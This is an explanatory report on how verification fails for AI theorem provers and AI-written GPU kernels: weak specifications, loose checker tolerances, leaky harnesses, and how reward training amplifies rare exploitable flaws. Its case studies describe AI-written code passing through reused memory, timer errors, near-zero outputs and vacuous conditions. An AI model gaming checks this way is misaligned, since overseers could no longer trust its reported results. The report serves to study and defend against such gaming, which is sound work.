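# Where exact verification fails: the specification, the checker and the surrounding harness

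## What "verified" means, and the three places it can fail

Verification means using a program to check that a piece of work meets a written condition. The work may be a mathematical proof, which a proof checker goes through step by step, or software, which a test suite runs on inputs with known answers. Formal verification, which produces a machine-checked proof about a program, dates back to the 1960s and is still laborious. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that published projects often need three to ten times as much proof as code. Formal verification is still used for only a narrow set of components, such as compilers and cryptographic software.

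AI developers adopted these tools for another reason. Automatic checking costs little and needs no human grader, so a program can score hundreds of thousands of outputs from a language model. Training can then reward the outputs that pass, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). AI theorem provers that write proofs in Lean depend on this method. Lean is a proof assistant, which combines a programming language for stating theorems with a program that checks their proofs. Some systems that write GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic of AI models on a graphics processor, also depend on RLVR. A kernel's score also depends on how much faster it runs than a reference version.

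In mathematics and code, the check is exact in the sense that fixed rules decide the verdict, not a person's opinion or a learned score. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) opens by calling the verifier in these fields exact, which is a fair description of the procedure. The paper then reports experiments that damage one stage of an exact checking pipeline at a time. In one, a checker applied its rules exactly but worked from an outdated policy with a single rule missing, and it gave the wrong decision in about 10% of 124,416 cases.

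### The chain behind a reported pass

A person who reads "verified" on a screen has seen a report and nothing else. To get from the report to the conclusion that the work is good, the reader has to accept a chain of four statements:

1. The harness reports a pass.
2. So the checker accepted this submission.
3. So the submission meets the specification.
4. So the submission does what its user wanted.

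The harness is everything that carries a submission to the checker and brings back the verdict: scripts, files, memory, timers, caches and, in Lean, the front end that translates source text. A faulty harness can report a pass when the checker did not accept the submission. The checker is the component whose acceptance counts as meeting the specification. In Lean this is the proof kernel, a small program that checks every finished proof; for GPU code it is the comparison of outputs on test inputs. A faulty checker can accept a submission that doesn't meet the specification. The specification is the written condition, either a formal theorem statement or, for GPU code, a reference program and the task description. If it differs from what its author meant, a submission can meet the specification but not the author's intent, even when the harness and checker work correctly.

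Work can be correct even when a step in its verification is broken. A prover may find a valid proof while the harness around it is faulty. The theorem is then true, but the harness's report of success gives no reason to believe it.

The chain also does not refer to what an AI system intended. NIST, the US standards institute, takes the same view of test results in a November 2025 background page, which says that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of how the model understood the rules. A program that returns the wrong answer by accident and passes is the same kind of failure as one that games the test.

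### From Lean source text to a report

A Lean proof starts as source text. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, a parser first turns the text into a syntax tree, then macros expand abbreviations, and finally the elaborator translates the result into Lean's core language. The elaborator fills in the many details that people leave out when they write mathematics, such as which kind of number a symbol stands for. For a theorem, it produces a statement and a proof term, an explicit object that records how the statement follows.

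The proof kernel then works out what the proof term proves and accepts it if that matches the statement under the rules of the logic. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing checkers, explains this design by the "de Bruijn criterion", which lets a reader trust only one fairly small program, however complicated the search for the proof was. The Lean Language Reference points out that tactics, the commands that automate proof steps, can contain errors without threatening soundness, because each has to produce a term that the proof kernel checks. Lean's own proof kernel is written in C++, and independent versions exist in Rust and in Lean itself.

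Acceptance is relative to axioms, the statements that a proof may use without proving them. Lean has three standard axioms, which mathematicians regard as harmless. It also has `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, which Lean treats as an axiom. The proof kernel accepts a theorem that depends on `sorry` because the theorem follows from that axiom, so somebody has to check the list of axioms to catch the missing proof.

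The report, the last stage of the pipeline, therefore needs more care than it seems to. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks and what each one rules out. The weakest is the pair of blue check marks in the editor. They mean that the proof kernel accepted a proof of this theorem from whatever definitions, theorems and axioms the file could see, and they appear even if an earlier lemma rests on `sorry`. A command that prints the axioms catches this. A separate program, lean4checker, replays the stored proofs through the proof kernel and catches code that slipped an unchecked theorem into Lean's memory. For proofs from untrusted authors, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs, the manual recommends Comparator, which checks the proof against a statement that the proof's author could not change.

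Even the command that prints a theorem's axioms is ordinary software. In a May 2025 discussion in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2025), the record of the Lean community's forum, Jason Rute asked that a planned checking tool avoid this command because it is user-interface code and could have bugs. The manual separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and every check it lists covers only the proof, not the specification.

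### From a reference program to a speedup

The standard benchmark for AI-written GPU code is *KernelBench* (2025). Each task supplies a reference program in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, and the AI must write a faster replacement. The harness runs both programs on five sets of random inputs of the prescribed shape and precision and compares the outputs.

The comparison cannot demand equality. Computers round, and two correct programs that add the same numbers in a different order end up with slightly different sums. KernelBench therefore allows a tolerance *t*. If *y* is a number in the reference output and *z* the corresponding number in the new output, the new one passes when

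|*y* − *z*| ≤ *t* + *t*·|*z*|

at every position. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, give the values: *t* is 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones. Setting *z* to zero in the formula shows a weakness. A zero passes wherever the right answer is itself smaller than *t*.

The harness then uses a timer to calculate the speedup, which is the reference program's running time divided by the new program's. KernelBench's summary score, fast_p, is the fraction of tasks on which the new code is correct and its speedup exceeds a threshold *p*. The UK government's *KernelBench* evaluation package defaults to five correctness trials, 100 timing trials, and a timer that runs on the GPU.

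Timing a GPU is harder than timing ordinary code, because the main program hands work to the GPU and moves on without waiting. A timer that measures the wrong queue of work, or stops before the queue is empty, records too little time. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later benchmark, reports that AI agents produced code that caused this error, and code that stored a result in one round of the timing loop and returned it in the next. It addresses these problems in the harness, which runs several trials on fresh random inputs and clears 256 MB of the GPU's cache before every timed run. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests code for a different family of chips, gives credit for speed only when it can validate the output and attribute the measured time to the submitted code.

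One simple check on the end product is to compare its running time with the fastest time the hardware allows. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update of the benchmark, calculates this limit for multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an Nvidia H100. The job takes about 137 billion operations and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion per second, so no program that does all the operations can finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds. A faster time proves that something went wrong, but a slower time doesn't rule it out.

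"Correct" means different things in the two pipelines. A Lean proof about a program holds for every input its statement covers, whereas KernelBench's verdict is based on the five inputs it sampled. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of having a model answer the same question many times, notes more generally that unit tests check code from the outside and are less comprehensive than proof checkers.

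### One small task, three failures

Consider a task simple enough to hold in the head: return the largest element of a list of numbers, fast.

Suppose the condition reads "the result is at least as large as every element of the list". A program that ignores the list and always returns the largest number the machine can represent meets this condition, and Lean's proof kernel would correctly accept a proof that it does. This is a specification failure, because the author forgot to require that the result occur in the list. The fix is to add that requirement, since no improvement to the proof kernel or the scripts would have prevented the failure.

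The checker can fail even when the condition is complete. Suppose it tests a program on five lists of 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1 and accepts any answer within 0.01 of the true maximum. The chance that a given list has no number above 0.99 is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.004%, so a program that always returns 1 will almost certainly pass. Test lists with a wider range of values would expose it. The equivalent failure in Lean would be a soundness bug, an error in the proof kernel that lets it accept a proof of a false statement, such as that the first element of every list is the largest.

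The harness can fail even when the condition is complete and the test lists are good. Suppose the harness runs the reference program first, stores the true maximum in memory and then releases that memory. The submission can request new memory, get the same piece with the old answer still in it, and return it untouched. The comparison finds the right number, and the timer records almost no running time. The checker has accepted the reference program's answer as the submission's own. Clearing the memory between the two runs would prevent this. A script that prints "verified" for a Lean proof containing `sorry` is also a harness failure.

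### Naming the place

The toy cases already use the rule for sorting real ones: name the place whose repair alone would have stopped the failure.

All three kinds of failure occur in practice. Tan trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on tasks in Dafny, a programming language that lets programmers attach conditions to their code and uses an automatic solver to check them. One packing problem required only that the result be at least zero, so a program that returned 0 passed verification. The solver and the harness both worked correctly. The fault was in the specification, which needed a stronger condition.

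Agarwal and colleagues found a checker failure in their own results. A softmax turns each row of a table into positive numbers that sum to 1. In one KernelBench problem, the rows are so long that every correct entry is about 0.0000025, thousands of times smaller than the error the checker allows for 16-bit numbers. One AI-written GPU kernel applied the softmax to short pieces of each row instead of the whole row, so its rows summed to 384. It passed with a speedup of 1.741, and the researchers treated it as their best result for two days. Another kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output, but it passed and scored 283. An output of all zeros passes on four of the 60 problems they used. Measuring the error relative to the size of the correct output catches both bad kernels without changing the task or the rest of the harness.

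The memory failure also happened. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a result that was far too fast. METR removed it after inspection and believes the code had received the same memory the correct reference solution used.

The rule leaves room for argument when more than one repair would have worked. When Agarwal and colleagues wrote their own benchmark, one problem in the first draft had outputs barely above the tolerance, the same defect they had just criticised in another benchmark. They fixed it by making the numbers in the reference setup larger instead of changing the tolerance, so the same fault looks like a badly chosen task in their benchmark and a bad comparison in the other.

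Code that works on the tested input sizes and fails on others is disputable for a similar reason. *Kernel Contracts* (2026), which proposes a language for writing such requirements down, discusses GPU code that was right on the benchmark's inputs and silently wrong on other inputs of the same declared class. It blames the measurement protocol for not testing held-out sizes. That is a checker failure if the task covered the whole class. If the task named only one size, the code met the specification, which was too narrow. Similarly, when a submission calls an existing library routine where the benchmark's designers hoped for new code, the type of failure depends on whether the task description forbade the call.

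Front-end bugs are the hardest to classify. The front end is part of the harness because it carries the proof to the proof kernel, but it also translates the theorem statement. If it turns a correctly written statement into a different one, the proof kernel rightly accepts a proof of the different one. Someone who reads only the translated version will see a misformalization, a formal statement that does not match what its author meant, while someone who thinks of Lean as a single program will see it approve a false theorem and call this a soundness bug. *Type Checking in Lean 4* makes the distinction according to how the proof is checked. Users have to trust the elaborator and the parser if the proof stays inside Lean, but not if it is exported to an external checker. The bug in Lean's `apply?` command that was found in work on AI theorem provers is one of these disputed cases.

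In a September 2023 exchange in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2023), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted a theorem whose statement was "False", together with Lean's report that it depended on no axioms. A custom tactic had put the theorem into Lean's memory without sending it through the proof kernel. This is a harness failure by the sorting rule, since replaying the stored theorems through the proof kernel exposes it and the kernel needs no change. A user who counts everything Lean does as "the checker" will disagree, but only about terminology. Counting cases requires one convention throughout, and reserving "checker" for the component that receives the finished proof causes fewer surprises.

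Lean also lets a proof run compiled code and trust the result, which shows up as an extra axiom. The proof can be invalid if the compiled program and the proof kernel would compute different values, so allowing the axiom makes the compiler part of the checker.

### What optimization does to rare flaws

A flaw that a model hits once in 10,000 outputs hardly matters to somebody who asks one question, but it does matter under optimization pressure, which is the selection of outputs by score through training, repeated sampling, evolutionary search or competition. The rates in the calculations below are invented for illustration; nobody has measured them for Lean or KernelBench.

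Repeated sampling is the simplest case. If each output hits the flaw with probability *r*, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one hit in *N* outputs is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*.

With *r* = 0.0001 and *N* = 8,192, this comes to about 56%. Tan notes that Goedel-Prover, an AI theorem prover, tried up to 25,600 candidates on its hardest problems. With that many candidates, the same flaw would have a 92% chance of turning up.

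The chance that a false solution is accepted also depends on how often honest solutions pass. If honest solutions pass at rate *a* and false ones at rate *r*, the first output to pass is false with probability *r*/(*a* + *r*). This is about 0.02% on an easy problem with *a* = 0.5, and 100% on a problem the model cannot solve. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) observed this effect on programming tasks with human-written tests. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false passes were more likely on the harder tasks that remained. When the study penalised each false pass, the best number of attempts was low even if computing was free. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) summarises the literature as showing that the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples keeps growing, roughly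 as a power law, as samples are added, but that false passes of unit tests limit what resampling can gain.

Training works differently, because it changes the rates themselves. In the textbook version the model maximises its average reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and the old distribution of outputs, and a number β sets the price. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has the short derivation. Write π₀(*y*) for the original probability of output *y*, π(*y*) for the new one and *R*(*y*) for the reward. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with the constraint that probabilities sum to one, gives

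log π(*y*) = log π₀(*y*) + *R*(*y*)/β + constant,

so the new probability is proportional to π₀(*y*)·exp(*R*(*y*)/β). Compare a flawed output that passes with one that fails, and the odds between them grow by a factor of exp(gain/β), where the gain is the difference in reward. With a gain of 1 and β = 0.1 the factor is exp(10), about 22,000. A flaw that started at 0.0001 ends up in about 69% of outputs, if nothing else passes.

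This result depends heavily on that last condition. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) stress in *Wrong the Same Way* that two outputs with the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other. At this optimum, outputs that exploit the flaw therefore gain probability only at the expense of outputs that fail. Suppose the model could already solve the problem honestly 1% of the time. Training with the same numbers would raise honest solutions to almost 99% of outputs and the flaw to about 1%, the same share it had among passing outputs before training.

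Proofs are scored pass or fail, so an invalid proof that passes gets the same reward as a valid one. GPU kernels are rewarded for speed, so a fake kernel that passes without doing the work can get a higher reward than a correct one. If a correct kernel gets a reward of 1 and a fake one gets 1.5, then with β = 0.1 the odds shift toward the fake by a factor of exp(5), or about 148, even where correct solutions are common.

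Flaws also compete with each other, but the table treats each rate separately, with a gain of 1, β = 0.1 and no honest solutions.

| Rate of the flaw | Outputs needed for an even chance of one hit | Chance of a hit in 8,192 outputs | Share of outputs after reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 690 | 99.97% | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 6,900 | 56% | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 69,000 | 8% | 18% |
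| 1 in 1 billion | about 690 million | 0.0008% | 0.002% |

If a model initially hits a weak specification in 1 in 1,000 outputs and a leaky harness in 1 in 100,000 on the same task, the first false pass comes from the weak specification 99 times out of 100. Both earn the same reward, so training keeps the odds between them at 100 to 1. After training, about 95% of outputs exploit the weak specification and less than 1% exploit the leak. With the specification repaired, the leak's share rises to 18%. The first failure to appear is therefore usually the one the model hits most easily, and repairing it exposes the next.

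Actual training departs from this formula, often in ways that increase the more probable answer's lead. Tan's run had no KL penalty. Li and colleagues show that when a model learns by small steps, with separate parameters for each prompt, the logarithm of the ratio of two equally rewarded answers' probabilities changes in proportion to (π₁ − π₂)(1 − *V*), where π₁ and π₂ are the current probabilities and *V* is the pass rate. The more probable answer's lead therefore keeps growing until nearly every answer passes.

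Real models share their parameters across prompts, so training on one problem can change the answers to others. Li and colleagues trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer on each. At the start, wrong answers held about 13% of the accepted probability, averaged over problems. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training reduced this to 2.5%, because all the problems that rejected the answer pushed it down. When the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem, the share ended at 16% on average, with single runs between 2% and 56%. At a higher learning rate the average rose by 60 percentage points. If this carries over to theorem proving, training would favour flaws in the harness, which tend to work on every task, over a slip in one theorem statement, which works once. But theorem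 proving is very different from single-digit multiplication, and even in this experiment the direction of the change depended on the learning rate.

Training doesn't favor a flaw that brings no reward. Its gain is zero and exp(0) is 1, so its odds relative to other failing outputs don't change. For example, manipulating the timer gains nothing in a run that rewards only correct proofs. Tan's reward function gave zero to any output that altered the stated conditions or switched verification off, but outputs could still earn reward by exploiting weak conditions. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, and the logged outputs that Tan inspected included constants and direct calls to helper functions that already contained the answer.

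Training can reinforce only what the model produces, so a model is very unlikely to learn to exploit a very rare flaw. Tan's run called the verifier about 200,000 times. Over that many outputs, a flaw that appears in 1 in 10,000 would be expected about 20 times, and one that appears in 1 in a billion about 0.0002 times. If a training run never revealed a bug in the proof kernel, there may be no bug, or it may have been too rare to appear or of no use for earning reward.

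The training record cannot show which accepted outputs are wrong, either. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) argue this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing two worlds with the same verifier, one in which every accepted output is correct and one in which some are wrong. Because the reward depends only on whether the verifier accepts, the prompts, outputs, verdicts and model updates have the same distribution in both worlds, and an alarm that reads only this record goes off equally often in both. More data from the same verifier does not help; some outside knowledge of correctness is needed, for example from auditing a sample by hand. Agarwal and colleagues had such knowledge by luck. They looked into the kernel that scored 283 because no real program for that task could be so fast, whereas the one that scored 1.741 looked like a good result.

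## Where verified software has turned out to have bugs

Researchers were looking for bugs in programs that had machine-checked proofs years before anyone trained a language model against a proof checker. The people who wrote those programs wanted them to work, and nobody was rewarded for flawed code that passed verification. The bugs found in them are therefore a baseline for where flaws occur without optimization pressure.

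### Three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several machines that must keep their data consistent even when messages get lost or a machine crashes. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs by reading the code and specifications, writing test cases and running a fuzzer, a program that exposes software to random or awkward conditions. The fuzzer duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and returned spurious system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

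The researchers found 16 bugs, and the developers had confirmed or fixed nearly all of them by publication. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Verdi, for example, erased its old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates in a way that allowed duplicate packets, and a duplicate could overwrite newer data. One crash happened in code that Verdi's tools had generated from the proved part, where a recursive function ran out of stack memory when a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not rule this out because it did not account for limited memory.

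Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to execute each request exactly once. The server did so anyway, but when the researchers changed seven lines to disable this behavior, the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their reading of the consistency property did not include exactly-once execution. In Chapar, a check in an example client program repeated the condition of the branch that contained it, so the check could never fail.

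The other three bugs were in the verification tools. In the first, IronFleet's build program read the verifier's summary of errors but not the later notice of a solver crash. If the solver crashed, the build program reported success for any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. In the second, a user who interrupted the verifier on Linux or macOS got a report that the files were verified. The third was a packaging mistake that kept the solver from starting, which triggered the first bug.

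The shim layer resembles a harness, but it runs alongside the finished program and has no part in the verdict. Its bugs are therefore faults in code that the verification didn't cover, or in resources that the proof assumed, rather than wrong "yes" verdicts.

| Component in the study | Bugs | Place of failure | Bugs that could let a wrong program pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | Specification | 2 |
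| Verification tools | 3 | Harness | 2, plus one that triggered another |
| Shim layer | 11 | Outside the verification | 0 |

This report places the interrupted verifier under "harness" because the faulty code handled errors and did no reasoning about proofs. The placement is debatable, since that code belonged to the verifier package, but Fonseca and colleagues make the same distinction when they note that neither of the critical tool bugs was in the verifier's core.

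The researchers found no bugs in the verified systems' protocols, which the proofs covered. Among 555 bugs reported over a year in four unverified distributed systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems had far more features and users. They attribute the lack of protocol bugs in the verified systems to redundancy, since a verified component goes wrong only if its code has a bug and a flaw in the verification happens to hide it.

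### A verified compiler

Six years earlier, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) had reported a similar pattern in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. A script compiles each program with several compilers, runs the compiled versions and compares their output. If one compiler's version gives a different output from the majority, that compiler probably has a bug. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers.

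One of the 11 was CompCert, which comes with a proof that the assembly code it produces behaves like the source program. Its developers wrote the proof in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. Csmith exposed six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in the unverified front end, which reads the C source. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. This flaw in the specification was harmless because the assembler, which runs next, rejected the oversized numbers. Csmith also found a handful of crashes.

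In about six years of processor time, Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which transform and optimize the program. It found bugs in those stages in all the other compilers tested. This is strong evidence, because the researchers had tuned Csmith to test those stages. The evidence is weaker for other parts of the language, since Csmith generated no programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion.

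John Regehr, who helped write Csmith, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1 and found no bug in CompCert. The unverified compilers did almost as well. GCC failed once in the first million, and neither GCC nor Clang failed in the second. If *N* independent tests all pass, the failure rate is below about 3/*N* with 95% confidence, so a million passes with no failures put the rate below about three in a million. That bound holds only for the kind of programs Csmith generates.

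*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews the bugs found in CompCert and two extended versions of it. None was in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, where unverified code expands and prints the assembly instructions. In one extended version, this code printed a "nand" instruction as "and", which computes the opposite result. The mistake persisted because compilers rarely need "nand".

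Their most instructive cases were errors in CompCert's specification, which lists the registers (the processor's own storage slots) that certain instructions overwrite. Several of these lists were incomplete. CompCert's output was still correct because it kept nothing important in the missing registers. But a developer could have added a standard optimization that relied on one of those registers, proved it correct against the faulty list, and ended up with a compiler that produced wrong code even though every proof succeeded.

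The checker also had flaws over this period. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate of one critical bug a year in Coq, but they trace no CompCert bug to these. They think it highly unlikely that someone would trigger such a bug by accident in a way that looks innocent to a reader and survives testing. Their argument assumes that CompCert's designers were not trying to prove false statements, so it does not cover the soundness bugs that people have found in Lean and Rocq by deliberate search.

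### Specifications that nobody had tested

A specification can be wrong for years without affecting the program. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) re-examined a C library that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had verified, and found a vacuous check and a faulty stand-in for a function. The verifiers had used the stand-in to keep the analysis manageable, but it hid an error in the specification. AWS had used code coverage, a record of which lines ran during the check, as a safeguard, but a line can run without the check testing anything about it. One of the bug reports led AWS to audit this library and related ones, and the audit found many similar problems.

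A dispute from February 2026 concerns libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company CE Labs. CE Labs had written that nobody had found bugs in its verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reported three. Two were in the formal specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for exchanging keys. One of these two was a wrong rounding constant, which made decompressing zero give 832 in one setting instead of the 0 the standard requires. The program itself computed the right value. A proof that the program matched this specification should have failed, but the build settings accepted the relevant module without checking its proofs.

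The third bug was a false lemma that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into a single bit. The default build skipped that check too, while the documentation listed the module as fully verified. This is a harness failure, because the project reported a pass for a check that had not run. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with CE Labs and gives only its own side, but the rounding error is easy to confirm by hand.

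### A compression library in Lean

In early 2026 the AI model Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, in Lean and proved theorems about the result, with little human guidance. Lean's chief architect, de Moura, described the project in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). The main theorem about the new library, lean-zip, covers all data *d* of less than one gigabyte and every compression level *k*:

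decompress(compress(*d*, *k*)) = *d*.

The size limit was a by-product of how Claude built the proof. By June, Lean (2026) was presenting a version in which the caller sets the maximum size.

De Moura argued that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit any fixed set of tests, whereas "a proof cannot be gamed" because it covers all inputs. A proof does cover all the inputs its theorem mentions, but this theorem concerns only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, so it does not establish how lean-zip handles a damaged or hostile file. A compressor and decompressor that both copied their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. Part of the evidence that lean-zip does more than this comes from ordinary testing, since the Lean version also passed zlib's existing test suite.

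*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April post by the blogger kirancodes, describes using another Claude agent to attack the library. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not see that the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 executions, and also used tools that detect memory errors. It found four inputs that crashed the program, and two bugs caused these crashes.

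One bug in lean-zip allowed a denial of service. The code that opens ZIP archives read a file's size from the archive's header and requested that much memory without checking the size against the actual file. A tiny archive whose header listed an enormous size therefore crashed the program. No theorem covered this part of the library, so the fault is a missing specification.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. When reserving memory, the runtime added a small fixed amount to the requested size. If that size was close to the largest number the machine can represent, the sum wrapped around to a small number. The runtime then reserved only a few bytes but let the program write far more, causing a heap buffer overflow. According to the release notes for Lean 4.29.1, dated 14 April 2026, such requests now produce an out-of-memory error. Lean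 4.28.1 brought the same fix that day.

The agent found no memory errors in the compression code that the proofs cover. But the fuzzing is weaker evidence for the theorem than the number of runs suggests, because the tools looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, which Lean's language design largely prevents even in unproved code. The post quotes Claude crediting the result to Lean's type system.

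Readers on Hacker News objected to the title. They argued that the proved code had held and that a bug in the runtime is not a bug in the proof kernel, so the original theorem would still stand once the developers fixed the runtime and the archive code. The blogger replied that people who run "verified" software run the whole program, so a crash affects them wherever it starts. Both sides are right, because they are judging different claims. The theorem was true, but it didn't mean that the program had no bugs. One commenter cautioned that separating the runtime from the proof kernel assumes that corrupted memory in one can't affect the other. Nobody in the thread showed that this bug had led Lean to accept a false proof.

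### Where flaws exist and where optimization finds them

The counts in these studies depend on where people looked. Fonseca and colleagues excluded the core of the verifier from their search, so the lack of bugs from the core in their list is only weak evidence that it was sound. They acknowledge that they cannot tell how many bugs they missed, and that 16 bugs in three systems is a small sample to generalise from.

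The location of most bugs also does not predict which one a search for high scores would exploit. If an AI system had written IronFleet or Verdi and earned a reward whenever verification passed, the 11 shim-layer bugs would have earned it nothing, because they do not change the verdict. The faulty build program did harm in normal use only on the rare occasions when the solver crashed, for instance for lack of memory, but under training any output that overloaded the solver would have earned the reward, on every task.

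Honest developers have some protection because their bugs go undetected only when the specification happens to miss them. If one function in 100 has a bug and the specification misses one bug in 100, then one function in 10,000 has an undetected bug. A system that resubmits until something passes also loses this protection, most of all on tasks it cannot solve correctly, because each attempt is another chance for a false pass.

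Fonseca and colleagues came close to measuring how quickly a search finds such a gap. They built a tool that disabled random pieces of IronFleet's code and checked whether the result still passed verification. For three functions, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to disable the protection against duplicate requests and still pass verification. If the attempts were independent, even the slowest search would succeed within 8,192 attempts about 64% of the time. The researchers had specified which functions to alter, so a search without that information would probably have taken longer.

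## Flawed theorem statements in benchmarks and open problems

IronFleet's specification had a gap even though experts wrote it for a single system. AI theorem provers work through thousands of formal statements, many of them translated from textbooks and competitions by language models. A benchmark counts a problem as solved when Lean's proof kernel accepts a proof of the formal statement, so an error in that statement can change a prover's score even if every proof is valid.

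### How a formal statement goes wrong

FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, includes one about a sequence *a*. For every positive whole number *n*, the terms at the divisors of *n* add up to 2^*n*. The task is to prove that *n* divides *a*(*n*). In Lean it reads roughly like this:

```
theorem divisor_sums (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n
```

In Lean, ℕ includes 0, so `∀ n` covers n = 0, which the original problem excludes. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty. The sum over that set is therefore 0, but 2^0 is 1, so the assumption `ha` requires 0 = 1. No sequence satisfies `ha`, which makes the statement vacuously true. A prover can finish it in a few steps by deriving a contradiction, without doing any number theory.

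Repairing the statement requires restricting both the assumption and the conclusion to positive *n*. If only the assumption were restricted, the conclusion would still require 0 to divide *a*(0) when *n* = 0. Zero divides only itself, and nothing would determine *a*(0), so the theorem would go from vacuous to false.

A statement can also have consistent assumptions and ask for too little. A problem in ProverBench, a benchmark from the Chinese company DeepSeek, says that for every real number α there are infinitely many fractions *p*/*q* within 1/*q*² of it. Without some unrelated errors, the formal version comes to this:

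```
theorem good_fractions (α : ℝ) :
    ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℤ, 0 < q ∧ |α - p / q| < 1 / q ^ 2
```

The formal statement replaces "infinitely many" fractions with "one for every *n*" and doesn't require the fractions to differ. A prover can give the same answer for every *n* by taking *q* = 1 and rounding α down to get *p*, because the error is always less than 1. Niels Voss pointed out the missing requirement in *ProverBench* (Rute, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum. Requiring *q* to be larger than *n* would restore the intended problem.

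A theorem statement that omits an assumption claims more than intended, because it has to hold in more cases. CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, once included the statement that the pairs among any 997 points in the plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints, without requiring the points to be distinct. If all 997 points coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the statement was false and no prover could solve it.

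A theorem is weaker than intended when a condition is missing from its conclusion. One textbook exercise is to prove that any group of 312 elements has a normal Sylow *p*-subgroup for some prime *p* that divides 312. The formal version left out both requirements on *p*, so a prover could choose *p* = 1, for which the subgroup contains a single element and the claim is trivial. Requiring only that *p* be prime would not be enough, since *p* = 5 does not divide 312 and gives the same trivial subgroup.

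These two cases come from *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), the broadest audit of Lean benchmarks so far. The audit says that both kinds of omission usually make a problem easier, which is right for omissions from the conclusion but not for omitted assumptions. Its main example of a missing assumption is also doubtful. The formal version of a linear algebra exercise omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which the paper calls essential. But the exercise only needs a subspace that complements the null space of a linear map. Every subspace has a complement, even in infinite dimensions, if one accepts the axiom of choice, which is among Lean's standard axioms. So the formal statement is more general than the exercise and still true.

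Other statements cover only part of the problem. A 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for when equality holds, but several copies of miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 olympiad-level problems, include only the inequality.

Lean's conventions cause a further class of errors. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input, so mathlib assigns default values where ordinary mathematics leaves an expression undefined. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does taking the square root of a negative number. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division of natural numbers drops the remainder, so 1/4 = 0.

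Truncated subtraction reverses the inclusion in another FormalMath problem. The claim is that the set *M* of numbers *a*² + 1 is a proper subset of the set *N* of numbers *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive integers. In ordinary arithmetic this is true, since *N* contains everything in *M* plus the number 1. With truncated subtraction, *b*² − 4*b* is 0 for *b* = 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the smallest number in *N* becomes 5. *M* still contains 2, so the formal statement is false.

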